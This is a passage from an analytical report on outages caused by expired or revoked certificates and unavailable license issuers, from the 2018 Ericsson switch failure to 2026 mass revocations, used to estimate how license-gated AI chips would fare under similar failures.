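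### Ofcom's decision

British law required O2 to take all appropriate steps to protect its network's availability as far as possible. Using a supplier did not release O2 from this duty, so Ofcom asked what O2 could reasonably have known and done about a fault in Ericsson's software.

Ofcom concluded that O2 had not broken any duty. O2's contract with Ericsson set conditions for testing and accepting new software, and Ofcom considered O2's test procedures robust. But nobody had told O2 about the hard-coded certificate or the risk it created, and O2 had not designed its tests to find such an error. Ofcom judged that further precautions would not have been "technically and/or commercially feasible" before the outage.

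That last judgment is open to question. On December 10, four days after its own outage, SoftBank made it a rule to test new software in the laboratory with the clock set to a future date. If a switch keeps restarting with its clock set two years ahead, the tester has found a problem without any information from the supplier, and without knowing that a certificate exists. BTW Media also notes that the US standards agency NIST had described outages from expired certificates in 2017, so the general hazard was familiar.

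Still, O2 was probably no less careful than its peers. After the outage, the Japanese ministry inspected the country's three mobile operators and found that they tested new software in several stages before wide use. It also found an urgent need for better control of certificates that operators couldn't see. This supports Ofcom's view that O2 had followed good practice for the time, though a weakness shared by a whole industry may still be cheap to fix.

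Members of the Japanese panels warned against relying too heavily on future-date tests. Software can fail on one particular day, such as the day of a leap second, and no tester can try every date. An expired certificate is easier to find because it stays expired, so one test with the clock set past the software's planned working life should reveal it. The same test will also flag certificates that the operator intends to renew, and someone has to separate those from the dangerous ones.

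Ofcom now expects operators to seek specific assurances that their suppliers have sound policies for certificates, follow them throughout the development of critical software, document any exceptions and test the result. It also began asking operators how they manage expiry dates. These assurances depend on the supplier's own records, so a supplier that has forgotten a certificate can give one in good faith. SoftBank took a more direct approach, moving by January 31, 2019, to software that let its own staff read and replace the certificates. That June it finished adding switches from a second manufacturer, which it planned to hold in reserve because running two makers' products together would cause other complications.

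The Japanese government was sterner with SoftBank than Ofcom was with O2. In a formal letter of guidance, *電気通信事故に関する適切な対応及び報告について（指導）* (2019), the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gave the company a strict warning and noted that this was its third serious accident of 2018. The letter deals mainly with how SoftBank responded: coordination between departments, contact with suppliers, and clearer information for customers, especially about emergency calls. The ministry also told SoftBank to share the lessons with its competitors. None of the demands concerned SoftBank's failure to find the certificate beforehand, so the letter doesn't contradict Ofcom's decision.

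### Trigger and cause

Some would object that the expired certificate only triggered the outage. Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, blamed "faulty software", and BTW Media argues that the expiry determined when the outage happened, while network design determined its consequences.

SoftBank's account of the mechanism supports this. Customers would have noticed nothing if the loss of monitoring had only raised a warning, and the network would have kept some of its capacity if half the switches had still been on the older version. O2's customers waited about five times as long for service to return as SoftBank's did after the same certificate expired, so most of the harm in Britain depended on how long the repair took.

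Even so, the certificate's end date contributed to the outage. The rule that made the switches restart had done no damage for nine months, until the certificate expired. The older software, which had no certificate, worked as soon as SoftBank reloaded it. An engineer deciding whether to put an end date into a product therefore has good reason to count this outage against doing so. But the outage's length and scale depended on so much else that there is little reason to expect every expired certificate to cause 23 hours of national disruption.

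Official statistics make such costs hard to add up. Ofcom received 410 reports of telecom incidents in the year to August 2019 and assigned each a single main cause, which it admits can be subjective. It attributed 273 to hardware failures, 105 to power cuts and one to a software bug. It has no category for expired credentials, so the totals don't show that a certificate caused one of the largest outages of the year.

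The case also can't be used to estimate how often hidden expiry dates go unnoticed. O2 and SoftBank are two separate examples of recovery, but only one example of a missed date, because both outages came from the same mistake at Ericsson. The outage is well documented because it was so large, whereas no public inquiry follows when an engineer finds a hard-coded certificate a month before it expires. Ericsson's final analysis would help show how the certificate escaped its checks, but BTW Media found no published version. The case is extreme in that the operators didn't know the certificate existed, whereas the owner of a licensed AI chip would know that each license had to be renewed.

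## One expiry date shared by many devices

An expired certificate in Ericsson's software stopped switches in Britain and Japan within minutes of each other because every copy of the software had the same expiry date. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which one cause disables many devices at once. It differs from separate lapses, such as when one owner forgets a renewal in March and another's renewal program breaks in June.

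Suppose a company has 1,000 devices, each with its own certificate and each with a 1 percent chance of lapsing this year. If the lapses are independent, so that one makes no other more likely, the company should expect about

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 lapses.

Now suppose that all 1,000 devices depend on a single certificate, which also has a 1 percent chance of lapsing. The average is the same, since

(0.99 × 0) + (0.01 × 1,000) = 10,

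but no year will ever have ten lapses. Nearly every year will have none, and a rare year will have 1,000.

| | 1,000 separate certificates | One shared certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of devices that lapse | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation (typical distance from the average) | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Chance that no device lapses | about 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance that all 1,000 lapse | effectively zero | 1 in 100 |

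The usual precautions work only when devices lapse separately. If the company keeps fifty spare devices, it can replace the ten that fail in an ordinary year. But if the spares are the same model and depend on the same certificate, they fail along with the rest. Technicians who can repair fifty devices a day would fix ten in a morning but need twenty days to fix 1,000.

Experience is also a poor guide to how likely a shared certificate is to lapse. If the chance is 1 percent each year, the company has an 82 percent chance of going twenty years without a lapse, and its managers could reasonably conclude that the arrangement was safe. With separate certificates, lapses happen often enough for managers to see how well their renewals are working.

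Sharing an expiry date can still reduce the average number of devices affected. A specialist team watching one certificate may be less likely to miss its expiry date than a busy owner watching their own. If the chance of a lapse falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the average falls from ten devices to one, although a lapse in the shared certificate would still affect all 1,000.

### Google's second-generation Chromecasts

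A Chromecast is a device that plugs into a television and plays whatever the owner selects on a phone. Before sending it anything, the phone checks the Chromecast's certificate to confirm the device is genuine. On March 9, 2025, phones began to reject two models from 2015, the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio. *Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025) quotes the error message, in which the Chromecast was labeled an "untrusted device".

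Google (2025) told users two days later that it had found the cause, but didn't identify it in its updates. Android Authority's *Here's how you can fix Chromecast authentication errors before Google does* (2025) describes how a Reddit user, tchebb, traced the fault to an intermediate certificate that Google had issued for only ten years. According to Cyber Security News (2025), the certificate was valid from March 12, 2015, to March 9, 2025. Those dates are exactly 3,650 days apart, which is ten years without the leap days. Whoever created the certificate probably entered a round number of days and didn't check the resulting expiry date.

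Each Chromecast also had its own certificate. According to a software developer who posted on Google's support forum, these certificates lasted twenty years and had about a decade left. A valid device certificate wasn't enough, because the phone checks the whole chain. First-generation Chromecasts kept working because their intermediate certificate also lasted twenty years.

The developer guessed that nobody at Google had set a reminder because the company normally used twenty-year certificates. Tchebb's findings suggest that the certificate's creator may instead have assumed the date would never matter, because until 2016 the part of Google's open-source browser code that verified Chromecasts seems not to have checked end dates. If so, the danger came from a later change to the checking software. Woodhouse feared the same thing would happen to PCs if firmware suddenly began to enforce end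 dates.

Nothing was wrong with the Chromecasts themselves, which stayed connected to Wi-Fi and could still receive updates from Google. Mensfeld (2025), investigating independently, found a hidden setting that made an Android phone skip the check. The phone could then send video and music again, though some apps might still refuse.

Many owners made things worse by trying a common fix, restoring their Chromecast to its factory settings. A reset erases the Wi-Fi details, which the owner must re-enter through a phone app. The app made the same certificate check and couldn't set up the device, so a reset Chromecast couldn't get online to receive a repair. On March 10 Google warned owners not to reset, but several replied that they had already done so on the advice of Google's own help pages. An outage of this kind prompts thousands of people to try the same remedy at once, so a harmful remedy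 affects many devices.

Google began sending out the fix on March 13. According to CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch* (2025), a user who examined the update found that its only significant change was a new intermediate certificate, valid until 2045, with the same key as the old one. That key had signed each Chromecast's own certificate, so the signatures could still be verified with the new intermediate certificate. Google therefore needed to issue only one certificate, rather than re-sign about 100 million, as one forum user had feared.

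By March 17, eight days after the expiry, Google considered the problem fixed for anyone who had not reset their Chromecast. Owners who had reset theirs, trying to fix it, needed a new version of the phone app, which did not reach all users until March 20. 9to5Google reported in May 2026 that the second-generation devices were still working properly.

### Cisco's vEdge routers

Companies use Cisco's vEdge routers to connect their branch offices over the internet. Central computers called controllers send the routers their routes and rules. The offices' traffic travels directly between routers through encrypted tunnels. Each router identifies itself to the controllers with a certificate built into its hardware.

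Cisco's *Identify vEdge Certificate Expired on May 9th 2023* attributes the outage to a public root certificate that expired that day at 06:57 UTC. The vEdge 100M, 100WM, 100B, 1000 and 2000 all depended on it. The vEdge 5000 and several other products in the same family kept working because they did not.

The routers' own certificates had many years left, but the root certificate above them had an earlier end date. In Cisco's example, an affected router displays an error that its certificate has expired, yet lists the end date as January 19, 2038. That is the last date many older computer systems can represent, so whoever chose it probably wanted the certificate to outlive the router.

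Much of the affected equipment shipped around 2013, according to Futuriom's *Cisco Viptela Customers Deal with SD-WAN "Time Bomb"* (2023), when the routers were a product of Viptela, a start-up that Cisco later bought. Futuriom adds that the chain involved several certificate authorities and that most of Viptela's former employees had left Cisco by 2023. Those conditions could easily have led people to lose track of the expiry date, but they don't prove that this happened.

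Some branch offices stayed connected after 06:57 because a router that lost contact with its controllers could keep its existing tunnels open and follow its last instructions until a timer ran out. Cisco had included this timer to keep routers working when they briefly lost contact with their controllers, but it also gave customers a grace period after the expiry.

Restarting a router reset its timers and ended the grace period. The router could then no longer read its own serial number or rejoin the network. Cisco therefore told customers not to restart the routers or send them new rules or settings. Even if a customer followed this advice, a power cut could restart a router and disconnect the office it served.

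Customers began the repair by installing corrected software on the controllers, which then accepted the routers again. Any router that had not restarted reconnected automatically. Customers then had to update every router before anything caused it to restart.

Routers that had already restarted needed much more work. A technician had to reach each one without using the failed network, for example by plugging a cable into it, and set its clock back to May 5. After two or three minutes the router could usually read its serial number. Once it had reconnected, the technician corrected the clock and installed the update. Early on, one customer reported on Cisco's user forum that the clock change had not worked on a test router (Cisco Community, 2023). Another customer there, who had 83 remote sites affected on the first day, called Cisco's interim advice to lengthen the timers a "band aid".

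Google had to deliver only one replacement certificate, but Cisco's customers were running many versions of its software, so Cisco prepared a dozen corrected versions. The oldest installations sometimes needed two upgrades. Cisco was still revising its instructions on May 13 and May 15, partly because some of the versions it had first recommended contained other faults. It advised customers who had installed those versions to upgrade again later. Each customer updated its own routers, so the repair wasn't complete until the slowest customer had finished.

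### Verifone's card terminals

On May 24, 2022, Verifone H5000 card terminals stopped working in shops across Germany. Basic Thinking's *Bundesweite Störung bei Kartenzahlung* (2022) lists the supermarket chains Aldi Nord, Edeka and Netto among the users. Benkelberg (2022), in *Karten-News I*, wrote that the affected terminals had been unable to take any card payments for more than a week. Way (2022), in *'No Card Payment Possible'*, reported that only Visa payments failed, but also that the terminals couldn't reach a network operator, which should have blocked every card. Customers could still pay in cash, or by card in shops with other terminals.

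The evidence for an expired certificate is weaker here than in the other cases. The payment company Unzer told merchants in its *H5000 Update* that the cause was a "certificate error", while Basic Thinking reported a software fault. Neither named a certificate or gave an expiry date. Thousands of terminals of one model failed together, and an expired certificate is a plausible cause but not a confirmed one.

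Verifone started sending out an update on Friday, May 27. The Local (2022), an English-language news site, reported the following Monday that staff had to update older terminals by hand. By then the new software had also proved too unstable to install everywhere. Verifone next supplied a package that revived dead terminals so that they could accept a modified update. *Keine Kartenzahlung*, an article on the pharmacy-staff site PTA in Love, reports that the payment company Payone first used the package with selected customers.

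It is hard to stay this cautious while shops are turning customers away. But if Payone had sent an unstable update to every terminal at once, it could have caused a second common-mode failure.

The sources differ on whether the terminals could be repaired over a network. Way wrote that this had worked for some, while Unzer told merchants that their terminals needed manual repair or replacement and set up an online order form. Both may be right if some terminals could still connect and others couldn't. Manual repair is slow when many terminals fail at once, because every affected merchant needs a technician or a spare terminal in the same week. The problem was still unresolved when Benkelberg's June issue went to press.

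### ServiceNow's connections

ServiceNow sells online software that large organizations use to manage their computer systems and handle requests from staff. Customers install a program called MID Server on their own networks to pass data between their internal systems and ServiceNow's cloud. In late September 2024, many of these installations lost their connection.

The Stack's *ServiceNow borkage shows cert management remains an Achilles Heel* quotes the company's explanation, an "expired TLS cross-chain certificate". Such a certificate usually links two roots, so that a device that trusts only one of them can accept certificates issued under both. it-daily's *Failure of ServiceNow SSL root certificate leads to disruptions* calls the expired certificate a root certificate and says more than 600 customers were affected.

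The lost connections ServiceNow listed were those to MID Servers and those between separate copies of its cloud software. So customers' staff could presumably still log in and work with records already in the cloud, while automatic exchanges with their own company's systems failed.

Callan and Soroko (2024), in *Root Causes 429*, thought ServiceNow had probably created the root certificate for its own use. They suspected that someone had botched a manual replacement rather than forgotten it, but acknowledged that the press reports left this unclear. Their podcast comes from Sectigo, which sells certificates and tools for managing them, so it has a commercial interest in their recommendation to hire outside experts. Their technical point holds regardless of that interest: a server loses its connections when its own certificate expires, but an expired root also stops every certificate below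 it from working.

The affected customers were separate organizations with their own machines, administrators and maintenance schedules. That separation would have kept most faults from spreading between customers, but it gave no protection here because they all had the same supplier and relied on the same certificate.

### What staggered dates can prevent

An issuer can keep credentials from all expiring at once by giving devices different end dates, which is called staggering. Suppose 100,000 AI chips have thirty-day licenses, each chip requests its next license when ten days remain, and no chip stores spares. Suppose the issuer then breaks down for twelve days.

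If the end dates are evenly spread, every chip has at least ten days left when the breakdown begins, so none halts in the first ten days. After that, 5,000 chips halt each day, and 10,000 have halted by the time the issuer recovers.

If all the chips have the same end date, there is a 90 percent chance that no chip halts and a 10 percent chance that all 100,000 do, depending on when the breakdown starts. The average is again 10,000 chips, so staggering the end dates removes the worst case without changing the average. Staggering also lets the operator investigate the first 5,000 halted chips while most of the others are still running. But if the breakdown lasts thirty days, every chip halts either way.

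Staggering the devices' own credentials doesn't help if a shared credential above them expires first. Let *d<sub>i</sub>* be the end date on device *i*'s own certificate, and let *c* be the earliest end date among the certificates above it in the chain. The device reaches its lapse at

min(*d<sub>i</sub>*, *c*).

If *c* is earlier than every *d<sub>i</sub>*, all the devices lapse on the same day, no matter how much their own dates vary. This is why the individual dates on the Chromecasts and vEdge routers did not matter.

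An issuer can stagger expiry dates in the shared layer too. If it divides 1,000 devices among ten intermediate certificates with different end dates, one missed renewal stops only 100 devices. Google had, in effect, divided its Chromecasts by generation, which is why the first-generation devices kept working. If each intermediate certificate has a 1 percent chance of lapsing, the average number of devices stopped is still ten, the same as with one shared certificate. But the chance that at least one group fails rises from 1 percent to about 9.6 percent, so the issuer has more frequent but smaller outages. The 9.6 percent figure assumes that the ten renewals fail independently, and a single team relying on one faulty reminder system could miss all ten.

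### Overlap and very long lifetimes

An issuer can also install a shared certificate's replacement well before the old one expires and have devices accept both in the meantime. Dell's *Secure Connect Gateway* (2024) describes such a change to the gateway that connects customers' Dell equipment to Dell's support service. The gateway's certificate was due to expire on March 21, 2025, and more than five months earlier Dell was telling customers to install updates containing both the old and new root certificates.

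Customers could update their products in any order, because an updated product would accept the gateway before and after the change. The gateway would check its certificate every night and switch to the new one 24 hours before the old one expired. Any product that had missed the update would then lose its connection. This kind of overlap gives people months to update their devices, but any devices they miss still fail together.

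Many makers of household devices try to avoid renewal. In *Addressing the Chromecast Certificate Expiration*, McAllister (2025) describes their standard practice as issuing one certificate per device and never replacing it. McAllister, writing for DigiCert, which sells certificates, argues that this approach is becoming untenable. The Chromecasts' certificate lasted ten years, but people were still using large numbers of the devices when it expired. An operating license can't rely on a distant expiry date, because it must expire while the chip is still useful.

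### Shared keys, firmware and clocks

Each AI chip in Petrie's design has its own licenses, and an issuer could easily stagger their expiry dates. The chips would still have several things in common.

All the chips would trust the regulator's public key. A key stored in firmware has no end date, so it can't expire the way the root certificate for Cisco's routers did. But if someone stole the matching private key, the regulator would have to stop using it, and every chip would need a new public key before it could accept another license. Staggering the licenses would spread the halts over several days or weeks, but every chip would still need the new key.

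Devices that run the same firmware also share its faults, as SoftBank found with its two switching centers. Suppose the firmware on an AI chip mishandled any license number above 1,000. Chips that had entered service together and run continuously would reach that number at about the same time, even if each had its own license with its own allowance. An operator could reduce this risk by running two firmware versions but would then have to maintain both.

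A device that compares end dates with a clock depends on that clock being right. If a faulty time server set every device in a building to the year 2050, all their certificates would appear to have expired, even if the issuer had staggered the end dates. Cisco's technicians and some Chromecast owners exploited the same weakness when they set clocks back to make an expired certificate pass. Chips whose licenses ended on a calendar date would also be vulnerable to a wrong date, but Petrie's chips would not, because they count clock cycles.

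## Outages that begin with the license server or the issuer

A company can renew every credential on time and still lose service, because it depends on the issuer. The issuer's servers may be down, or they may be running but wrongly refuse a customer who has paid. The issuer may also cancel credentials that were working. Early renewal protects a customer well against server downtime, but much less against cancellation.

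### MathWorks and the licenses that kept working

MathWorks sells MATLAB, which engineers and scientists use for calculation and simulation. On May 18, 2025, criminals attacked the company with ransomware, software that disables a victim's systems to extort money. The services that failed included account sign-in and the License Center, a website where customers activate and manage licenses. MathWorks' status log, *May 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2025), shows sign-in working again on May 21. Customers could activate licenses again on May 28, but the License Center wasn't fully restored until June 5, 18 days after the attack.

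Two accounts of how this outage affected users differ, but both can be right because customers' copies of MATLAB got permission to run in different ways. *Mathworks / Matlab ransomware May 2025* (2025), a post on the scientific-computing site scivision.dev, reported that people worldwide had trouble starting MATLAB. National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan told users in its *MATLAB Website Service Interruption Notice* that installed copies were working as usual.

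Some copies of MATLAB required the user to sign in to a MathWorks account. People at the University of Pittsburgh couldn't sign in until May 21, according to Pitt IT's *Vendor Issue Affecting MATLAB Software* (2025). Other copies got permission from a license server that the customer ran. TU Dortmund, a German university, told its staff that they could keep using MATLAB through its own server, which needed no MathWorks account and sent MathWorks no data. Anyone setting up MATLAB on a new computer had to wait for downloads and activation to return.

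MathWorks had been steering customers toward sign-in. According to scivision.dev, it had effectively required customers to use its own servers by default for about five years. *MathWorks Licensing for HPC Centers and Community Portals*, a notice posted on a forum for computing centers, describes a plan to move campus computer rooms from licenses shared through a server to licenses for named users. MathWorks would continue to support shared licenses on computing clusters, the nearest equivalent here to an AI data center, until it had developed something better suited to clusters.

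A customer that runs its own license server depends on that server from day to day, rather than on the vendor's computers. Institute of Science Tokyo's *[Failure Report] 2024-07-04* (2024) describes a MATLAB license server that stopped for about 14 hours, ran for three and a half, then stopped again for nearly four days, including a weekend. The institute later improved its detection of such failures. In Sweden, LUNARC's *MATLAB availability restored* (2025) attributes two days of errors in January 2025 to Lund University's license server. These failures lasted about as long as the loss of sign-in at MathWorks, but each affected only one institution.

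MathWorks' *May 2025 Ransomware Incident* (2025) describes the attack as financially motivated and not the work of a nation state. Investigators saw no sign of the attackers after May 18, so nearly all of the 18 days were spent on recovery. An attacker could likewise halt AI chips without forging a license, by keeping the issuer from signing new ones until the chips' existing licenses expired.

### Adobe's lost sign-in

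Adobe's customers had a similar but shorter outage in May 2014. Adobe sells Photoshop and other design software by subscription as Creative Cloud, and customers sign in with an Adobe ID. The sign-in service failed during routine database maintenance, with no attacker involved.

Printweek's *Adobe Creative Cloud users suffer 24 hour outage* reports that Adobe acknowledged the problem at 2:22 p.m. Pacific time on May 14 and said at 10:26 the next morning that it had found the cause. Service returned at about 5 p.m. that day. TNW's *Adobe says day-long Creative Cloud outage was not a security issue* (2014) reports that the outage lasted 28 hours.

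Creative Cloud had more than a million subscribers, but probably far fewer lost the use of their software. Adobe told TNW that most people who had signed in before the outage noticed no effect. BBC's *Adobe apologises for global Creative Cloud failure* reported the same of people using downloaded software offline. Their copies already had permission to run. The outage mainly hurt people who needed something from Adobe that day, such as a new sign-in, a download or a file from its online storage.

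### Let's Encrypt stops issuing

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority that gives websites free certificates, deliberately stopped issuing them on May 8, 2026. Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026), a copy of the authority's status page, shows that all issuance stopped at 18:37 UTC and resumed at 21:03, 146 minutes later.

The reason was a missing entry in some certificates near the top of the chain. In September 2025 Let's Encrypt had created two new root certificates and linked them to its older ones with cross-certificates, like the one ServiceNow blamed for its outage. A policy in force since that June required such certificates to state that they were for identifying web servers. Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) acknowledges that these did not. Eight months after creating them, Let's Encrypt went back to issuing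 from its older root and replaced the faulty certificates. It did not revoke its users' certificates, which still met the rules.

The halt immediately affected other companies' customers. *Let's Encrypt Suspends Issuance* (2026), from the web-hosting company MODX Cloud, warned that customers couldn't add or renew certificates. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had the same problem with certificates from Let's Encrypt. But IsDown's *Certificate Issuance through Let's Encrypt unavailable* (2026) notes that existing certificates still worked and that other authorities, such as Google's, could still issue new ones.

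The halt probably took down very few websites. Most Let's Encrypt certificates last ninety days, and renewal programs usually make their first request about thirty days before expiry, so a program that failed that evening could try again the next day. A website owner can also switch to another certificate authority, but the owner of an AI chip that accepts only one regulator's signature would have to wait for that regulator.

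### How much slack an outage uses up

An issuer outage shorter than the slack does not stop anyone who already has a credential. The effect of a longer outage depends on its length *T*, the length of a license *L* and the slack *s*. Suppose that chips store no spare licenses, that a new license replaces the old one as soon as the issuer signs it, and that end dates are evenly staggered. Each chip renews when its license has *s* left, so at any moment the chips' remaining time is spread evenly between *s* and *L*.

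A chip lapses if it has less than *T* left when the outage begins. For an outage longer than *s* but no longer than *L*, the share of chips that lapse is therefore

(*T* − *s*) ÷ (*L* − *s*).

If chips wait until the last moment to renew, *s* is zero and the share is simply *T* ÷ *L*. A halt of 146 minutes would then stop

146 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 10 percent

of chips on daily licenses, but only

146 ÷ 43,200 ≈ 0.3 percent

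of chips on thirty-day licenses.

The next table uses the same calculation to show the share of AI chips that each real outage would have stopped, given its length.

| Outage | Length | Daily licenses, no slack | 30-day licenses, no slack | 30-day licenses, 7 days of slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt issuance, 2026 | 2.4 hours | 10% | 0.3% | none |
| Adobe sign-in, 2014 | 28 hours | all | 4% | none |
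| MathWorks sign-in, 2025 | about 3 days | all | 10% | none |
| MathWorks license activation, 2025 | about 10 days | all | 33% | 13% |

Chips that lapse don't all stay stopped for the whole outage. With no slack, some lapse at the start and others just before the issuer recovers, so the average wait is *T* ÷ 2. Averaged over all the chips, including those that never stop, the time lost is

(*T* ÷ *L*) × (*T* ÷ 2) = *T*² ÷ 2*L*.

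For the 146-minute halt, that comes to 7.4 minutes of lost time per chip on daily licenses and about 15 seconds on thirty-day ones. Because *T* is squared, doubling the length of an outage quadruples the lost time, until the outage is long enough to stop every chip. An issuer with chips on this schedule would therefore gain more by halving the length of its outages than by halving their number.

Eleven days of slack would have covered every outage in the table, but slack also delays a halt the regulator intends. Stored licenses have the same advantage and drawback.

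Neither precaution helps a chip that has no license yet. A newly installed chip would be unusable from the first minute of an outage, as Photoshop was for a designer who had signed out. Any chip that restarted during the outage would also be unusable under Petrie's variant in which every start requires a new license. The formula also leaves out renewals that fail on the owner's side while the issuer is working normally.

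### Windows Genuine Advantage refuses valid copies

Windows Genuine Advantage was Microsoft's system for checking whether a copy of Windows was properly licensed. On Friday, August 24, 2007, its servers began flagging paying customers' copies as not genuine.

Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that someone accidentally sent unfinished code to the servers customers were using. Those servers did not yet have a related change to the encryption of product keys, so they rejected requests that should have passed. Engineers removed the code within thirty minutes. That fixed activation, which a new copy of Windows must complete, but not validation, a separate check of whether the copy is genuine. They had expected to fix both and lacked the monitoring to see that validation was still failing.

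Validation failed from about 3:30 p.m. Pacific time on Friday until 11:15 a.m. on Saturday, nearly 20 hours, according to Microsoft's *update on validation issues*. The company counted fewer than 12,000 affected PCs. Only PCs that attempted validation during those hours could receive an incorrect result.

These PCs kept running in a degraded state. They lost some visual effects, optional updates, and a feature that improved speed, but still received security updates. The built-in antivirus program detected every threat it normally would but removed only the severe ones. The desktop displayed a message that the copy of Windows was not genuine. The message stayed until the PC passed a new check, which owners could request on Microsoft's website.

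Many people asked why Microsoft didn't assume that copies were genuine when its servers failed. Microsoft replied that it did, and that if the servers were down, "your system will pass validation every time." The outage that weekend didn't test this claim. The servers were running but returning wrong results, so the rule for unresponsive servers didn't apply. The claim also covered only validation. Microsoft didn't say that a new copy would count as activated if the activation servers were unreachable.

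Cherry (2007), in *Windows Genuine Advantage Outage*, criticized Microsoft for refusing to call the failure an outage. Customers who had lost features had little reason to care about the distinction, but it matters to engineers because a device that keeps working when it gets no answer can still stop when it gets a wrong one.

A reader who commented on Microsoft's post suggested that the company could have disconnected the servers while it repaired them, so that PCs would get no answer and pass validation. Microsoft had learned of the problem by Friday evening. If its claim about unreachable servers was accurate, disconnecting them then would have spared everyone who tried to validate overnight.

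An issuer of fail-closed licenses couldn't use that remedy, because a chip that gets no answer also stops. But in Petrie's design, wrongly refusing a chip a new license would do no more harm than an outage of the same length, because the chip could still use up the licenses it already had. Those licenses would give no protection if the issuer could send a signed order to stop immediately.

A wrong refusal may take longer to recognize than an outage because it looks like a judgment about one customer. In another comment under the post, a software developer in Germany described accusing a son and a daughter's friend of stealing the license key, then spending two hours online and on the phone with people who knew nothing about the fault. If a regulator's software wrongly refused licenses to one data center, the center's owner and the regulator's staff might also start by looking for a violation.

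### DigiCert's 24-hour deadline

Certificate authorities sometimes have to revoke working certificates that nobody has misused. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, requires an authority to revoke any certificate it issued in breach of those rules. Browser makers can stop trusting an authority that doesn't comply.

In July 2024, DigiCert found that it had broken the rules for checking that customers control their web addresses. One way for customers to prove control is to add a random value from DigiCert to the address's public records. The rules required an underscore in front of the value, and DigiCert had sometimes left it out. Rowley (2024) reports in *DigiCert*, the company's incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, that DigiCert had to revoke 83,267 website certificates within 24 hours.

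DigiCert notified customers at 22:36 UTC on July 29. Many customers didn't see the notice in time, and some mistook the email for a scam. Most had no software to replace certificates automatically, and even some who had it couldn't finish in a day.

The next day, DigiCert (2024) announced that some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace their certificates without interrupting services. It offered customers in exceptional circumstances an extension until August 3. So many applied that DigiCert's staff couldn't review the requests, and on August 1 the company extended the deadline for every customer who had not finished replacing certificates. It completed the revocation on August 3, about five days after the notice.

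DigiCert took a risk by waiting. Google's Chrome team said it had no authority to grant exceptions and told DigiCert that the decision was its own, though the team later agreed that customers had faced real difficulties. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), a critical blog post from that week, notes that Google had just announced that Chrome would stop trusting another certificate authority, Entrust, partly for revoking certificates too slowly.

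Alegeus Technologies, which runs benefits websites for American employers, sued DigiCert for breach of contract on July 30. According to heise online's *DigiCert*, it won a temporary restraining order that delayed the revocation by up to seven days. A judge can grant such an order without hearing the other side. CA/Browser Forum's slides, *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), date the order to about 20 hours after DigiCert's notice.

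Alegeus argued that revocation would cut people off from their healthcare accounts, while a week's delay would not harm DigiCert. According to the slides, customers agree in advance to immediate revocation whenever the rules require it. The slides call the order an "existential threat" to the system. If customers could routinely get such orders, certificate authorities would have trouble revoking even certificates that posed a real danger.

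The owner of a licensed AI chip might also sue, but an operating license runs out by itself, so a court would have to order the regulator to sign a new one. The court in the DigiCert case only had to order the company not to revoke working certificates, and American courts are generally more reluctant to compel an action than to forbid one. The chip's owner would also have to win before its licenses ran out.

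### GoDaddy's incorrect document

The certificate authority GoDaddy had to withdraw nearly five times as many certificates in October 2026 because of a mismatch with its own documentation. Each certificate authority publishes a document that specifies what its certificates contain. According to GoDaddy's first incident report, Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy* (2026), an outsider noticed that some certificates had policy identifiers and links that differed from those in the document.

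GoDaddy stopped issuing certificates, corrected the document and then resumed. Pingoru's *SSL Certificates Degraded* (2026) recorded the disruption to new certificates from 00:34 UTC on October 14. GoDaddy still had to revoke the certificates it had issued before the correction.

The rules allowed five days, until October 18, to revoke certificates after this kind of breach. GoDaddy contacted customers by email, text message and phone, but according to its follow-up report on Mozilla Bugzilla, it had revoked only 170,566 of the 404,607 certificates it first counted by the deadline. Antipov (2026), in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор*, gives a corrected total of 403,643 certificates as of October 22. GoDaddy had revoked 378,067 of them, and the other 25,576 had already expired.

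Some of the Gibraltar government's websites used these certificates. GBC's *Government websites inaccessible following error by website security company* (2026) reported that the sites might be unreachable or show security warnings while staff replaced the certificates. Nobody had broken into the sites, but visitors couldn't tell that from the warnings. Antipov reports that the government advised people not to bypass the warnings or enter personal details.

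| | DigiCert, July 2024 | GoDaddy, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Missing underscore in a check of who controls a web address | Certificates did not match a published document |
| Certificates affected | 83,267 | 403,643 |
| Time the rules allowed | 24 hours | 5 days |
| Revoked by the deadline | none | 170,566 |
| Time taken to finish | about 5 days | 8 to 9 days |

Both issuers missed their revocation deadlines largely because they waited for customers to install replacements. An issuer can revoke thousands of certificates quickly, but each customer has to update its own servers and won't start until it has read the notice. The delays broke the rules but probably prevented many outages.

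Other authorities also carried out mass revocations in 2026. *Compliance Update* (2026), from the authority SSL.com, attributes one in April to a supplier's software, which had carried out the required checks in a way that broke the rules, although the results were correct. In July, HARICA, which supplies certificates to academic networks, arranged to revoke nearly four months' worth of server certificates. *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), from the Czech academic network CESNET, warned administrators that these included certificates they had just renewed because of an earlier incident, so those who had followed the first instructions had to renew again.

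Some revocations are urgent. The certificate authority eMudhra had generated the private keys of eight intermediate certificates so badly that anyone could work them out from the certificates. An attacker with one of these keys could have impersonated any website to a program that didn't make further checks. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates on October 17, 2026, the day the browser makers received proof.

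eMudhra then decided to leave the global market for website certificates, as Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026) reported. No amount of slack covers the permanent loss of an issuer, though it gives customers time to find another. AI chips whose issuer closed would need a new public key before they could accept anyone else's licenses.

Certificate authorities can prepare for a mass revocation by rehearsing it, which Mozilla requires them to do every year. Let's Encrypt (2026) described its latest rehearsal, which used a test system and an imaginary breach of the rules. The exercise included sending customers' renewal programs a signal to replace their certificates immediately. DigiCert did not yet support that signal when it needed it in 2024. A chip regulator could hold similar rehearsals with a small group of test chips.

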